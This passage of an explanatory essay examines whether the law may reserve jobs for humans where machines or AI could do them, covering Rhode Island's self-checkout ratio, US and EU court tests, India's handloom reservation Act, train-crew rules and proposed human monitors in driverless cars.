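# Can societies lawfully restrict efficient AI to keep social life centred on humans?

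## The question and the legal tests that decide it

Many legal systems reserve certain jobs and decisions for people even where a machine could do the work as well or at lower cost. Some of these rules are older than the computer, such as the licensing requirements for doctors and lawyers. Others are new, including the many rules on artificial intelligence (AI) that US legislatures have produced since 2025. A *human-reserved role* is a job, office or decision that the law allows only a human to perform, or that must have a human present.

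Rhode Island extended the idea to supermarket cashiers in June 2026. A new law requires grocery stores with self-checkouts to run at least one staffed checkout for every three self-checkouts in operation (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026, *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed*). The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the trade publication Grocery Dive describes it as the country's first statewide ratio of its kind. Its sponsors worried that self-checkouts overtax workers and frustrate shoppers, especially older ones. The grocery workers' union, UFCW (2026), called it a win "for both consumers and workers". A store that breaks the rule faces a fine equal to the wages of one full shift, according to PaymentsJournal's *Rhode Island's Self-Checkout Law Could Become a National Model*, so it would save little by leaving a checkout unstaffed.

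Customers can scan, bag and pay at these machines without any employee. The state has chosen to give up part of that saving to keep a person at the till. May a society refuse a benefit to keep people in a role?

The stakes look modest in a supermarket, but they grow with the number of roles that AI can fill. They are largest for anyone who worries about *gradual disempowerment*, the gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the people those systems used to need. If people have influence partly because employers and governments depend on them, a law that preserves this dependence might also preserve people's influence.

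### The forms such laws take

The Rhode Island ratio is one way the law can require a human. Rinehart (2026) distinguishes five in *Human-by-Law*, an essay on the legal limits to AI's economic effects.

The strongest restrictions govern who may perform an activity. Occupational licensing bars anyone without a licence, and a machine cannot apply for one. By Rinehart's count, about a fifth of US jobs require some formal certification. Because a licence covers the activity regardless of the tool used, these rules can restrict new technology even when a human operates it. A federal court in North Carolina, for example, upheld a restriction on drone operators because their maps and models amounted to "surveying", which the state reserves for licensed surveyors.

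Other laws require a human to be involved, regardless of who or what does the work. US freight trains must carry two crew members, while some European railways run with one. Rhode Island's staffed tills are another example. Some rules specify who makes the decision. An AI system may summarise all the evidence about a patient, but a doctor must make the diagnosis. Others specify who controls the machine. Autopilots do much of the flying, but a commercial airliner still needs a pilot and a copilot. The law may also specify who is responsible, as when corporate officers certify regulatory filings or a broker-dealer supervises its trading algorithms.

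These forms preserve different things. A rule that requires a person to be present saves a job but may leave its holder with nothing to decide. If the rule instead requires a person to take responsibility, it may secure only a signature, and one officer can sign for a great deal of automated work. Judging whether such laws keep people influential, rather than just employed, therefore starts with their form.

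Rinehart's "who decides" category now covers enough legislation to need subdividing. These measures are usually called *human in the loop*, meaning that they require a person to review, approve or be able to override what an automated system does. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, sorted recent US legislation of this kind into four groups, though several of the examples are bills, not laws.

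| Kind | What it demands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple human review | A person takes some part in the decision | A 2025 Virginia law under which AI may not make critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement" |
| Worker in command | The worker can reject, modify or override the output | The federal Right to Override Act, a 2025 bill for healthcare workers |
| Extra weight for the worker's evaluation | The reviewer must gather independent evidence | A 2026 California bill on hiring, firing and promotion |
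| Protected functions | AI may not perform certain named tasks at all | A 2025 Texas law against using algorithms to deny healthcare benefits |

The top and bottom rows differ considerably. "Human involvement" could mean a glance at a screen. Under some of the bills that Khan examined, any human review exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI, so a cursory check is enough to avoid disclosure. The California employment bill is much stricter because a manager must compile separate evidence about a worker and cannot simply approve a score. Critics doubt that even a well-drafted review requirement has much effect in practice, an objection that is part of the question of disempowerment.

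### Rational basis review in the United States

A US business challenging one of these laws in court will usually begin with the Fourteenth Amendment, which bars states from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process, or denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. How closely a court examines the law depends on what it regulates, as the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002). A law that burdens a fundamental right such as voting, or sorts people by race, must serve a compelling purpose and fit it closely. A law that sorts people by gender must serve an important purpose. Nearly all business regulation falls outside both groups and receives *rational basis review*, under which a law stands if a legislature could reasonably have thought that it served a legitimate purpose.

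The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955). Oklahoma had barred opticians, who grind lenses and fit frames, from fitting or duplicating a lens without a prescription from an optometrist or ophthalmologist. A trial court found part of this restriction irrational, reasoning that an optician with ordinary skill and a mechanical device could measure the power of a fragment of a broken lens and work out the prescription. The case is relevant here because the state insisted on a professional even though a machine could supply the information.

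The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law. Justice William Douglas conceded that it might impose "a needless, wasteful requirement in many cases", but left the legislature to weigh the costs and benefits. Lawmakers might have concluded that a prescription was necessary often enough to justify requiring one every time. Or they might have wanted each change of glasses to involve a medical expert, because eye examinations can reveal hidden disease. Douglas admitted that the law fitted this second aim badly, since it did not require a new examination, but said a law need not be perfectly consistent with its aims. The Court added, quoting an earlier chief justice, that for protection against bad laws people "must resort to the polls, not to the courts".

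In practice, the test now works roughly as follows. The court presumes that the law is valid. The challenger must disprove every conceivable reason for it, including reasons that no legislator had in mind, and the judges may supply reasons that the state's lawyers missed. The state can rely on "rational speculation" without data. The court may not ask whether a milder rule would have worked as well, or strike the law down because it may not work.

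Rhode Island's ratio should easily pass this test, because a legislator could rationally believe that some older shoppers struggle with self-checkouts and that more staffed tills would help them. Nobody would have to prove either belief.

A law is harder to defend when the only purpose a court can find for it is to protect people already in the trade. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that purpose is legitimate, largely in cases about coffin sales.

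*Craigmiles* concerned a Tennessee law that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets. A licence took two years of training, and students testified that caskets and urns made up no more than five per cent of the curriculum at the state's one accredited mortuary school. Tennessee argued that the rule protected public health and consumers. The Sixth Circuit rejected these arguments because independent sellers did not handle bodies, state law did not require a casket for burial, and licensed sellers' caskets were no safer, though their mark-ups were typically 250 to 600 per cent. The only remaining purpose was to protect licensed sellers from competition, and the court held that protecting "a discrete interest group" in this way is not a legitimate purpose.

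Two years later another appeals court upheld an almost identical Oklahoma law. In *Powers v. Harris* (2004), the Tenth Circuit majority held that favouring one in-state industry over another is itself a legitimate state interest, provided that the law breaches no specific constitutional provision or federal statute. It therefore did not need to accept the consumer-protection argument. It read the precedents in *Craigmiles* as mostly concerning states that shut out trade from other states. It also pointed to Supreme Court rulings that let Iowa tax riverboat slot machines more lightly than racetrack ones, and let New Orleans keep most food carts out of the French Quarter while exempting long-established vendors. The majority worried that, because states constantly hand out economic favours, a principled rule against doing so would put every licensed profession at risk.

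Judge Timothy Tymkovich agreed with the result but not with that reasoning. He wrote that in every case the majority cited, the Supreme Court had found some public good beyond the favour itself, such as historic preservation or economic development. This seems the better reading of the precedents, and the Fifth Circuit adopted a similar one in *St. Joseph Abbey, et al v. Paul Castille, et al* (2013). The challengers were Benedictine monks in Louisiana who had lost their timber income to Hurricane Katrina and started selling plain wooden caskets for $1,500 and $2,000. To sell them lawfully, they would have needed embalming facilities, a parlour for thirty people and a full-time funeral director. Licensed funeral directors and embalmers held eight of the nine seats on the board that tried to stop them.

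The court ruled for the monks. It held that a state may protect an industry if it can connect the protection to the public interest, even with a reason thought up afterwards. But the reason "cannot be fantasy", and a challenger may use evidence to refute it. The court rejected Louisiana's reasons because the facts contradicted them. Residents could already build their own caskets or order them online from another state.

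In *Sensational Smiles, LLC v. Mullen* (2015), the Second Circuit sided with the Tenth Circuit on economic favouritism. The case concerned whether only dentists may shine an LED lamp at a customer's teeth during whitening, and the court had a second ground for its decision because some evidence showed that the lamps could do harm. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2016, which left the matter open, as Trotter (2016) noted in *Supreme Court declines to answer important economic liberty question*.

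The split probably matters less for human-reserved roles than the strong language of these opinions suggests, because a state can nearly always name a purpose besides protecting incumbents' income, such as safety, accountability or help for people who find machines difficult. The casket laws were unusual because no such reason held up under scrutiny. They also set one group of sellers against another. None of these courts had to decide whether keeping people in work that machines could do counts as protecting a trade or as a separate public interest.

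A state rule that passes rational basis review can still be invalid under US law if it discriminates against commerce from other states or if federal law displaces it, which is called *preemption*.

### The European proportionality test

European Union law starts from the opposite presumption, that firms and professionals may sell goods and services and set up businesses across the member states. A government that restricts this right of *free movement* must justify the restriction.

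The standard formula comes from the European Court of Justice's *Gebhard v Consiglio dell'Ordine degli Avvocati e Procuratori di Milano* (1995). Reinhard Gebhard, a German lawyer, had opened his own chambers in Milan and used the Italian title *avvocato*, for which the local bar suspended him for six months. The Court accepted that a member state may reserve an activity for people who hold a particular diploma or belong to a professional body, where the general good justifies it. That is a licence in Rinehart's first sense, and EU law has no objection to it in principle. But a national measure that hinders free movement, or makes it less attractive, must meet four conditions:

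1. The state applies it without discrimination.
2. An "imperative requirement" in the general interest justifies it.
3. It is suitable for achieving its objective.
4. It goes no further than necessary to achieve that objective.

This is a version of the *proportionality test*. Constitutional courts in Europe and elsewhere often also ask, as a separate step, whether the gain is worth the burden on the person who bears it. The *Gebhard* formula has no such step.

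Its effect is easiest to see in a case about taxis. In 2018 the Barcelona metropolitan authority restricted private-hire cars, which customers book in advance, often through an app. It required operators with a national licence to get a second, local one, and capped local licences at one for every thirty taxi licences. With 10,523 taxis licensed in the area, that allowed about 350 cars. Fifteen firms sued, some with links to international online platforms, and a Catalan court asked the European Court of Justice for guidance. The Court answered in *Prestige and Limousine* (2023).

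Both measures restricted the freedom to set up a business, so the Court examined their purposes. Barcelona had three main ones: to preserve good, safe and accessible taxi services by balancing taxis and private-hire cars, to manage traffic and public space, and to protect the environment. The Court accepted traffic management and environmental protection. It rejected the economic viability of taxis because protecting a business or trade from competition for its own sake is a *purely economic aim*, which cannot justify a restriction on free movement. The classification of taxis as a "service of general interest" in Spanish law made no difference, because a national label does not change a measure's purpose. The authority also could not rely on the quality and safety of taxis, since capping private-hire cars does not in itself make taxis better or safer.

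The cap then had to serve the two remaining aims, and Barcelona lacked evidence that it did. The challengers argued that private-hire cars reduce the use of private cars, and that operators already had to provide their own parking. Neither the authority nor the Spanish government refuted this. When asked at the hearing, the government said it knew of no study of how these cars affected the city's traffic or environment, or of what the regulation would achieve. The Court also saw milder options, such as limits at certain hours, traffic restrictions in certain areas, or emission standards. The cap could not stand unless the Catalan court found evidence that the Court in Luxembourg had not seen. The second licence had better prospects. It could survive if its criteria were objective and known in advance, and if it did not repeat checks already made for the national licence.

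The European test is much stricter than the one in the US casket cases. The EU Court of Justice rejects the aim that sufficed in *Powers* without examining the evidence. A US court would also have supplied a hypothetical reason for the one-to-thirty ratio, whereas the European judges wanted to see a study.

A European version of Rhode Island's law would therefore need more preparation. Helping older shoppers might count as a general interest, but the government would have to show that requiring one staffed till for every three machines serves that interest, and explain why one staffed till per shop would not be enough. It would also be wise to say little about the profits of rival shops, because protecting them could be treated as a forbidden economic aim. Some protective aims are not economic in this sense. Public order and human dignity have supported outright bans, and trade law makes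 separate exceptions for culture.

### Permitted, required, wise

Arguments about these laws often run together three questions that have different answers.

The two tests determine whether a law is permitted. A court that upholds a law reserving a role for humans has found only that the legislature was free to pass it.

A law is *required* only if a higher rule, such as a constitution or a treaty, obliges the state to keep a human in place. The cases above cannot settle whether such a duty exists, because in each one the challenger argued that the authorities had done too much, and nobody argued that they had a duty to act. A government may therefore be free either to require human cashiers or to allow their replacement. The argument for a duty is much stronger for some roles, such as judges.

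Whether a law is *wise* depends on its benefits and drawbacks. The judges in *Powers* openly separated this question from whether the law was legal. They did "not doubt" that the casket law might be wasteful, and told the challengers to take their complaint to Oklahoma's voters, although bills to change the law had already died in committee three times. Rinehart and Khan also focus mainly on whether laws are wise, and either could be right about a law that is legally valid. Rinehart thinks the many requirements for human involvement could limit how deeply AI transforms the economy, while Khan fears that many of the new requirements are too weak to protect the workers they mention.

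A sensible law can still be unlawful. Barcelona capped the number of private-hire cars because it believed thousands more would clog its streets. It may have been right, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the cap because nobody had checked whether they would.

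## India's reservation of cloth for handlooms

The American casket cases did not settle whether a state may protect people from a machine simply because they need the work. India's Supreme Court has answered that question for weavers. Since 1950 the Indian government has reserved certain kinds of cloth for handlooms, which weavers power themselves, and barred motor-driven power looms from making them. The current law is the Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act of 1985.

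The Act bans power looms, which let one worker do the work of several, for the cloth it reserves. A power loom still needs a worker, so the Act does not reserve weaving for humans the way a licence reserves surgery for doctors.

### How the Act works

Under *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* (India Code, 1985), the central government decides which articles to reserve for handlooms. It must first consider the recommendations of an advisory committee, whose members it chooses, and be satisfied that the reservation is necessary to protect and develop the handloom industry. The committee looks at what handlooms make for mass consumption, what they have traditionally made, how many jobs a reservation would probably create, and the interests of people in the industry. It may consider other matters, but the Act does not require it to consider what the cloth will cost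 buyers. Parliament can amend or cancel a reservation order.

Once an order reserves an article for handlooms, anyone already making it on a power loom has three months to stop. Inspectors may enter workshops and seize the cloth and the loom, which an offender normally forfeits on conviction. The Act restricts only production, so it does not stop shops from selling imported machine-made cloth. The government may let power looms make a reserved article for export if handlooms cannot meet foreign demand.

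Parliament changed the penalties with effect from 16 June 2026. An offender now faces up to three months in prison, a fine of 10,000 to 25,000 rupees (about $105 to $263) per loom, or both. The previous limits were six months and 5,000 rupees per loom, according to the trade publication Apparel Resources. The amendment was part of a wider effort to reduce criminal penalties for businesses, and it also replaced prison with fines for people who give inspectors false information or withhold their records.

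The list of reserved articles has halved since 1986, from 22 to 11. A new advisory committee reviewed it between 1993 and 1995, and the government adopted the shorter version in July 1996. In *L. Shankaraiah And Ors. vs Union Of India (Uoi) And Ors*, a decision of the Andhra Pradesh High Court, Justice V.V.S. Rao (2004) described how the government removed some articles, including shirting, tablecloths and dusters, and merged others, such as three separate entries for sarees that became one. Because of these mergers, the reduction in reserved goods was smaller than the two totals imply, though the government also widened the exceptions for sarees.

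The present list comes from a 2008 order, which Indian Kanoon's *Section 19 in The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* (1985) reproduces. It covers everyday items such as towels, bedsheets, shawls and lungis (cloths that men wrap around the waist), each with technical limits. A power loom may not weave a cotton or silk saree with a solid woven border. It may weave a chiffon saree, or one that is more than 45 per cent man-made fibre, so much of the saree market remains open to machines.

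### The Supreme Court's reasons

The government wanted a separate Act partly to end litigation. Power-loom owners had repeatedly challenged the earlier orders, which rested on general laws about essential goods. The courts had upheld the orders, but the cases hampered enforcement. The new Act was also immediately challenged in the Supreme Court.

The owners relied mainly on Article 19(1)(g) of the constitution, which gives citizens the right to carry on any occupation, trade or business. The state may impose "reasonable restrictions" on that right in the interests of the general public. The owners argued that a total ban on making certain cloth went beyond a restriction, that it gave handlooms a monopoly, and that it could not serve the public because power looms made the same cloth more cheaply. They also claimed that the Act breached Article 14, which guarantees equality, by treating two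 kinds of weaver differently.

Justice S. Mohan (1993), in *Parvej Aktar And Ors vs Union Of India And Ors*, rejected these arguments for a unanimous bench of three. He wrote that the order created no monopoly because it reserved only what handlooms had traditionally made and left power looms plenty of other cloth. He also found the two kinds of loom different enough to justify different rules. Handlooms employed many times more people for the same quantity of cloth, mostly in villages, and a government study team had estimated in 1974 that every new power loom put six handlooms out of action.

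Mohan's main reason was employment. Handloom weaving provided more rural work than anything except farming, and the weavers were poor and had no other livelihood. He accepted that power looms might produce cloth more cheaply. But if the government's aim was to keep rural weavers in work, "nothing worthwhile can be said against" the reservation.

He found support in the constitution's Directive Principles, which are goals that the state should pursue but courts cannot directly enforce, so a weaver could not have used them to sue the government for failing to reserve cloth. Article 43 directs the state to seek work and a living wage for all workers, and to promote cottage industries in rural areas. Article 46 directs it to promote the economic interests of the weaker sections of the people. These articles come closer to requiring protection than anything in the American or European cases.

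The judgment is weaker on whether the ban was necessary. Mohan quoted a 1960 precedent that calls for special care when a ban is total. Under that precedent, a court should weigh the harm to individuals against the public benefit and ask whether the restraint goes further than it must, much as in the European proportionality test. He then declared that even the complete exclusion of power looms would be reasonable, without working through those questions. The government's lawyers did address whether subsidies would have been enough, saying that the handloom industry was sinking despite the various concessions it already had.

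Mohan also argued that reservation could not seriously threaten power looms, because they had multiplied under it since 1950. But he had already quoted the 1974 study team's finding that the power-loom sector made reserved cloth "whenever it has found it profitable to do so". Since owners had largely ignored the rule, the growth in power looms was weak evidence of how much obeying it would cost them.

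His point that the government could revise the list was better supported, because under the government's own rules the advisory committee was to review it at least once a year. But in the 2004 case, when 317 power-loom owners complained that the committee had missed its annual reviews, Rao held that the rule was not mandatory.

### Evasion and inspection

The 1974 study team explained why the early orders failed. Workshops with up to four power looms could lawfully make eight of the reserved items. Once cloth had left a workshop, inspectors could rarely prove that it came from a larger one. Owners also delayed prosecutions by going to court, and power-loom workshops in Maharashtra openly produced coloured cotton sarees.

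The 1985 Act removed the exemption for small workshops, but the Supreme Court suspended enforcement until the 1993 judgment. In Andhra Pradesh, which had about 172,000 handlooms, officials registered no cases in the first years after the judgment and only four by 2003. When the owners in Rao's court complained of arbitrary raids, he replied that, judging by these figures, the state was not implementing the Act properly.

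State handloom departments and central field offices carry out the inspections with some central funding, the textiles ministry told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in the Lok Sabha's *Status of Institutional Credit* (2025). They now visit far more looms than they used to. The figures below come from the Parliament of India for 2012–13, a minister's reply in the Lokmat Times for the years to February 2022, and a ministerial answer on the handloom industry, the Lok Sabha's *हथकरघा उद्योग* (2026), for later years.

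| Period | Power looms inspected | Cases | Cases per 10,000 looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 249,344 | 72 | 2.9 |
| Nearly four years to February 2022 | 1,114,667 | 218 | 2.0 |
| 2022–23 | 188,642 | 53 | 2.8 |
| 2023–24 | 384,860 | 98 | 2.5 |
| 2024–25 | 397,777 | 57 | 1.4 |
| 2025–26 (part of the year) | 205,282 | 34 | 1.7 |

Inspections more than doubled between 2022–23 and 2024–25, while the number of cases barely changed. Perhaps most owners now obey the law, which is easier now that the list is shorter and has more exceptions. Or perhaps inspectors miss most violations or choose not to act on them. In Andhra Pradesh, inspectors usually seized the cloth and took no further action, so the number of cases may understate the violations they found.

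Some mechanised copying of reserved cloth may also be lawful. *Inactive act* (2008), in the magazine Down To Earth, criticised the government for accepting that one such method fell outside the Act.

### Output, jobs and earnings

Handlooms have lost ground to power looms, though the figures conflict. The government told the Supreme Court that handlooms wove 3,514 million of the country's 11,956 million metres of cloth in 1984–85, or about 29 per cent. The power-loom owners in the 2004 case said the handloom share had fallen from 24 per cent in 1980–81 to 17 per cent by the time they sued, and that their own had risen from 47 to 75 per cent. The handloom side claimed 25 per cent, and both sides had reasons to choose figures that helped their case.

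By the owners' figures, large textile mills did much worse than handlooms, and their share of output fell from 20 per cent to 5. The mills had no reserved products, but a 1985 expert committee blamed their difficulties on the power looms' lower wages and taxes and large-scale evasion of labour law. The mills' decline is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened to hand weavers without the Act.

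The official handloom census of 2019–20 counted 3.52 million weavers and allied workers, who do jobs such as winding and dyeing, down from 4.33 million in the previous census a decade earlier. Over the same period, the number of handloom households rose from 2.78 to 3.14 million. NCAER's *Counting Handloom Weavers in India*, a note from an economic research institute in Delhi, calls the contrast puzzling. Fewer people may each have been working more, since the average rose from 183 to 208 days a year. Other official surveys find far fewer weavers. The national labour force survey implies about 1.45 million, even including power-loom workers, though it misses some seasonal migrants.

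Most of these households are poor. In the third census, their earnings averaged 36,498 rupees a year, or about 3,000 a month, and an estimated 99 per cent of weaver households earned less than 5,000 a month. By 2019–20 the share of handloom households below 5,000 had fallen to 67 per cent, according to Textile Value Chain's *Number and Per Capita Income of Handloom Weavers* (2020). That fall overstates the improvement, because 5,000 rupees bought much less after a decade of inflation.

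Weaving reserved cloth can pay especially badly. Subhas Sarkar, in *Regarding economic condition of weavers in Bankura Parliamentary Constituency, West Bengal*, told the Lok Sabha that weavers in his constituency earned 20 to 25 rupees for each gamchha, a light cotton towel on the reserved list, and made two or three a day. That is at most 75 rupees a day, which he said was less than unskilled labourers earned on the government's rural employment scheme.

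These figures don't show how many weavers would have left the trade without the Act, and the two latest censuses both took place long after reservation began. Hand weavers also receive cheap loans, subsidised yarn, insurance and help with marketing, any of which might keep them in the trade. A better test would compare people who wove shirting, which the government removed from the reserved list in 1996, with people who wove lungis, which stayed on it. Even that test would measure the effect of a rule that inspectors in at least one large state were hardly enforcing.

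### Whether the reservation is worth its cost

The economic objection is that the Act keeps people in badly paid work at other people's expense. If handlooms need several times as much labour to make the same cloth, either the cloth must cost more or the weavers must earn less. Many reserved items are ordinary clothes and household goods, so poor families bear part of any price increase. The ban also takes work from power-loom workers, and the looms' owners say that there are millions of these workers and that not all of them are rich. On this view, the government would do better to let power looms make the cheaper cloth and either help weavers directly or train them for other work.

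Defenders reply that weavers often have no other work to turn to. A parliamentary committee warned in the late 1970s that unchecked power looms would increase rural unemployment and drive villagers to industrial areas in search of work. *National Handloom Day 2026* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, reports that women make up more than 72 per cent of handloom workers and that nine in ten handlooms are in rural areas. Weavers usually work at home, which may matter to women who cannot easily take a job elsewhere. The bureau also says the Act protects India's cultural heritage, since families pass down regional designs and techniques. The heritage argument is stronger for tie-dyed silk sarees than for plain towels.

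Defenders of reservation have a good case that ending hand weaving suddenly would be cruel, but a weaker case that reservation gives weavers a decent life. The Supreme Court relied on Article 43, whose aims include "a living wage" as well as cottage industries, and many weavers evidently do not earn that wage.

Better equipment may do more for weavers' pay. Although the government protects handloom weaving from machines, it now subsidises some automation within the trade through electronic jacquards, which use digital controls to lift individual threads. The bureau reports that average daily wages rose from 360 to 560 rupees among weavers who received them, but the figure comes from the ministry running the scheme and has no comparison group. The devices also seem to conflict with NCAER's definition of a handloom as one that works "without the use of any electricity".

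## Train crews and driverless vehicles: laws that require a person on board

India's handloom Act protects jobs, and its defenders say so. American rules on train crews have a similar effect, but governments have defended them as safety measures. Better machines can therefore undermine the case for the crew rules in a way they can't for the handloom Act. Once a train or car runs as safely without the extra person, supporters of a law requiring one need another reason for it.

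### Arkansas's six-man crews

In 1907 Arkansas required a crew of six on freight trains of more than 25 cars: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. In 1913 it also required six men for switching, the work of sorting and moving cars within cities. Both laws exempted short railways. Several states had such "full-crew" laws, but by 1967 Indiana was the only other state to require as many as six men, and only on longer trains.

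Firemen originally tended the furnaces of steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives, which have no furnace, began to replace steam in the 1930s. The railways kept firemen on under a 1937 agreement with the firemen's union, but by 1959 they had decided that the job was pointless. The dispute nearly caused a national strike in 1963, but Congress sent it to arbitrators, who let the railways drop firemen from 90 per cent of diesel crews. Arkansas law still required them, so a group of interstate railways sued in 1964.

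The railways called the requirement "featherbedding", meaning that it made them pay for workers they didn't need. They accepted that a fireman was a valuable lookout on passenger trains, where only he and the engineer rode in the cab. But they argued that on freight trains other crew members could keep watch and help with repairs. The unions replied that firemen also passed signals, inspected the engine and took over if the engineer fell ill. They added that trains had grown longer and faster, and that more cars were using the level crossings.

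In *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas sided with the railways. The judges found that by the mid-1950s neither the fireman nor the third brakeman did significant safety work on freight trains. No neighbouring state had a rule that affected these railways, and Arkansas's own short railways moved the same freight cars with crews of two to six, apparently without trouble. Between 1964 and 1966, while railways across the country were cutting crews, accidents rose and casualties fell, but both trends had started before the cuts. As far as the judges could tell, smaller crews had not substantially affected safety, except that fewer employees were on duty and at risk of injury.

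The railways said the extra men cost them $7.6 million a year in wages. Dropping them would have added some expenses, such as overtime, but the judges still thought the burden "out of all proportion to the benefit, if any". They struck down both laws under the Due Process Clause and the Commerce Clause, which courts read as barring states from unduly burdening interstate trade.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad Co.* (1968). Justice Hugo Black held that the trial judges had no authority to overrule the legislature on safety when the evidence conflicted, and that a lack of convincing statistics was not enough reason to reject the legislature's view. He did not claim that the laws made trains safer. Railway employees had described serious accidents that a fireman's warning helped to avert. Even the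 arbitrators, whose report the railways relied on, thought some engines still needed firemen because they lacked a working dead-man control, a device that stops a train if the engineer collapses.

Black also refused to put a dollar value on the extra safety and compare it with the wages. He wrote that it was "difficult, at best" to weigh financial losses against lives and limbs, and left the people of Arkansas and their representatives to decide how much society should pay for safer railways. The railways also argued that the laws were too oppressive to satisfy due process. Black answered in a single paragraph, citing *Lee Optical*, the case about opticians and spectacle lenses, and saying the point needed no further consideration.

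The Court never decided whether protecting jobs could by itself have justified the laws. The state and the unions had made that argument at trial, saying that the laws were valid "economic legislation" even if they no longer helped safety. The trial judges declined to rule on it because earlier courts had treated the laws purely as safety measures. In a footnote, they doubted that Arkansas's own constitution would allow an economic justification.

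Arkansas voters repealed the state's full-crew laws in 1972, with nearly 63 per cent in favour. They had refused to repeal them in 1958 and again in 1970, when they voted 54 to 46 per cent against repeal (Ballotpedia, *Arkansas Full Railroad Crew Laws, Initiated Act 1 (1970)*). The 1972 measure also protected current employees against losing their jobs or earnings (Ballotpedia, *Arkansas Full Railroad Crew Laws, Initiated Act 1 (1972)*), which may have won over some people who had voted to keep the laws. Voters in Washington State had already repealed their own law and left freight crews to bargaining between railways and unions (Washington State Legislature, 1967).

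### The federal two-person rule

The average train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s. On most trains today, an engineer drives while a conductor looks after the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. The debate now is over whether trains can run without the conductor too.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, took up the issue after July 2013, when an oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, killing 47 people. It proposed a two-person minimum in 2016. In 2019 it dropped the proposal, because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, and tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021. The agency then resumed work on a two-person rule, which took effect in June 2024.

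Arkansas had fixed the number at six whatever the circumstances, but the FRA's rule allows several exceptions. Small and mid-sized railways can run one-person freight trains if they notify the agency and take certain precautions, such as fitting an alerter, which brakes the train if the engineer stops responding. They generally need permission to start carrying hazardous materials this way. The largest railways can in principle replace the conductor with technology, but they must apply for approval and show that running with one person would be "as safe or safer" than running with two.

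Six railways and two trade associations challenged the rule in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, and the Eleventh Circuit ruled against them by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. Courts examine an agency's rule more closely than a state's economic law. The agency must stay within the powers Congress gave it and explain its decision reasonably, so judges cannot uphold its rule for reasons the agency did not give, as they can with a state's law under rational basis review.

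The FRA had no statistics showing that two people were safer than one, but Judge Robin Rosenbaum, writing for the majority, held that it did not need any. The agency could rely on research into how engineers and conductors share mental work, on the growing length of trains, on faults in new automatic braking systems, and on what railway workers had told it. One former engineer described a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or the bell. The conductor saved the child by running out onto the nose of the locomotive to give a warning. Rosenbaum reasoned that major accidents are rare but can be catastrophic, and that an agency required to have statistical certainty would have to wait for people to die before it could act.

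Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented. She pointed out that the agency was relying on largely the same research it had found inadequate in 2019, and that it had not identified any accident caused by having one person on board instead of two. Canadian investigators could not conclude that crew size contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster.

Branch also objected that the agency's estimate of the rule's cost, $6.6 million over ten years, left out the second crew member's wages. The agency had reasoned that the big railways already used two people on their main lines and so would pay nothing extra. The majority thought it speculative that the rule would stop them from switching to one-person crews, since they could apply for approval. Branch's argument seems stronger, because a rule meant to stop railways from dropping conductors too soon will, if it works, make them pay conductors they would otherwise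 have dropped. The amount is unclear. The agency estimated the net labour cost of its 2016 proposal, which had different exceptions, at only about $2 million over ten years.

The ruling left the rule in force. The Biden administration wrote the rule, and the locomotive engineers' union, BLET, gave the Trump administration "full credit" for defending it. Opponents have also sought repeal in Congress, where Eric Burlison, a Republican representative, introduced a bill in September 2025, according to Progressive Railroading's *GOP takes another whack at FRA's train-crew rule* (2025). The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* calls safety a "guise" for the rule.

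Even if that suspicion were right, the FRA could not defend the rule in court solely as a way to keep conductors employed, because Congress gave it power to make rules for railway safety. A legislature has more freedom to choose its reasons for a law.

### Human monitors in driverless cars

City councils have begun to propose similar rules for robotaxis, and some of their members do mention jobs.

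A proposed ordinance in Boston would ban commercial driverless services until the city had studied their effect on ride-share drivers' employment (Bloomberg, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*, 2025). It would mainly affect Alphabet's Waymo. An advisory board would then recommend whether to admit the vehicles. The Teamsters and three other labour organisations would have seats on the board, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the plan. Any permit would also have to require a "human safety operator" in every vehicle who could intervene. This condition would apply whatever the study found, which suggests that the sponsors have already decided against fully driverless services.

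In late October 2025, Gabriela Coletta Zapata, the councillor chairing the committee, said the proposal needed more work before a vote (Claims Journal, 2025). A state bill, *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (Massachusetts Senate, 2025), would require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles carrying passengers or goods anywhere in Massachusetts.

Minneapolis came closer to having such a law. Some council members wanted a human monitor in the driver's seat of every driverless taxi, citing both safety and the possible loss of work for Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). The companies would have had to pay these monitors at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*, 2026). The council passed an ordinance requiring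 a person in the vehicle, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. On 15 October 2026 the council failed to override the veto (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026).

An Arkansas fireman helped the engineer by keeping a lookout. A monitor in a Waymo would probably have less to do, because the car needs no help on most journeys. In Rinehart's terms, a rule requiring a monitor specifies who controls the machine.

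### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

The trial judges in Arkansas complained that the accident statistics were unsatisfactory as evidence for either side. The evidence on driverless cars is much better, at least for Waymo, because the company publishes how many miles its cars drive with nobody at the wheel.

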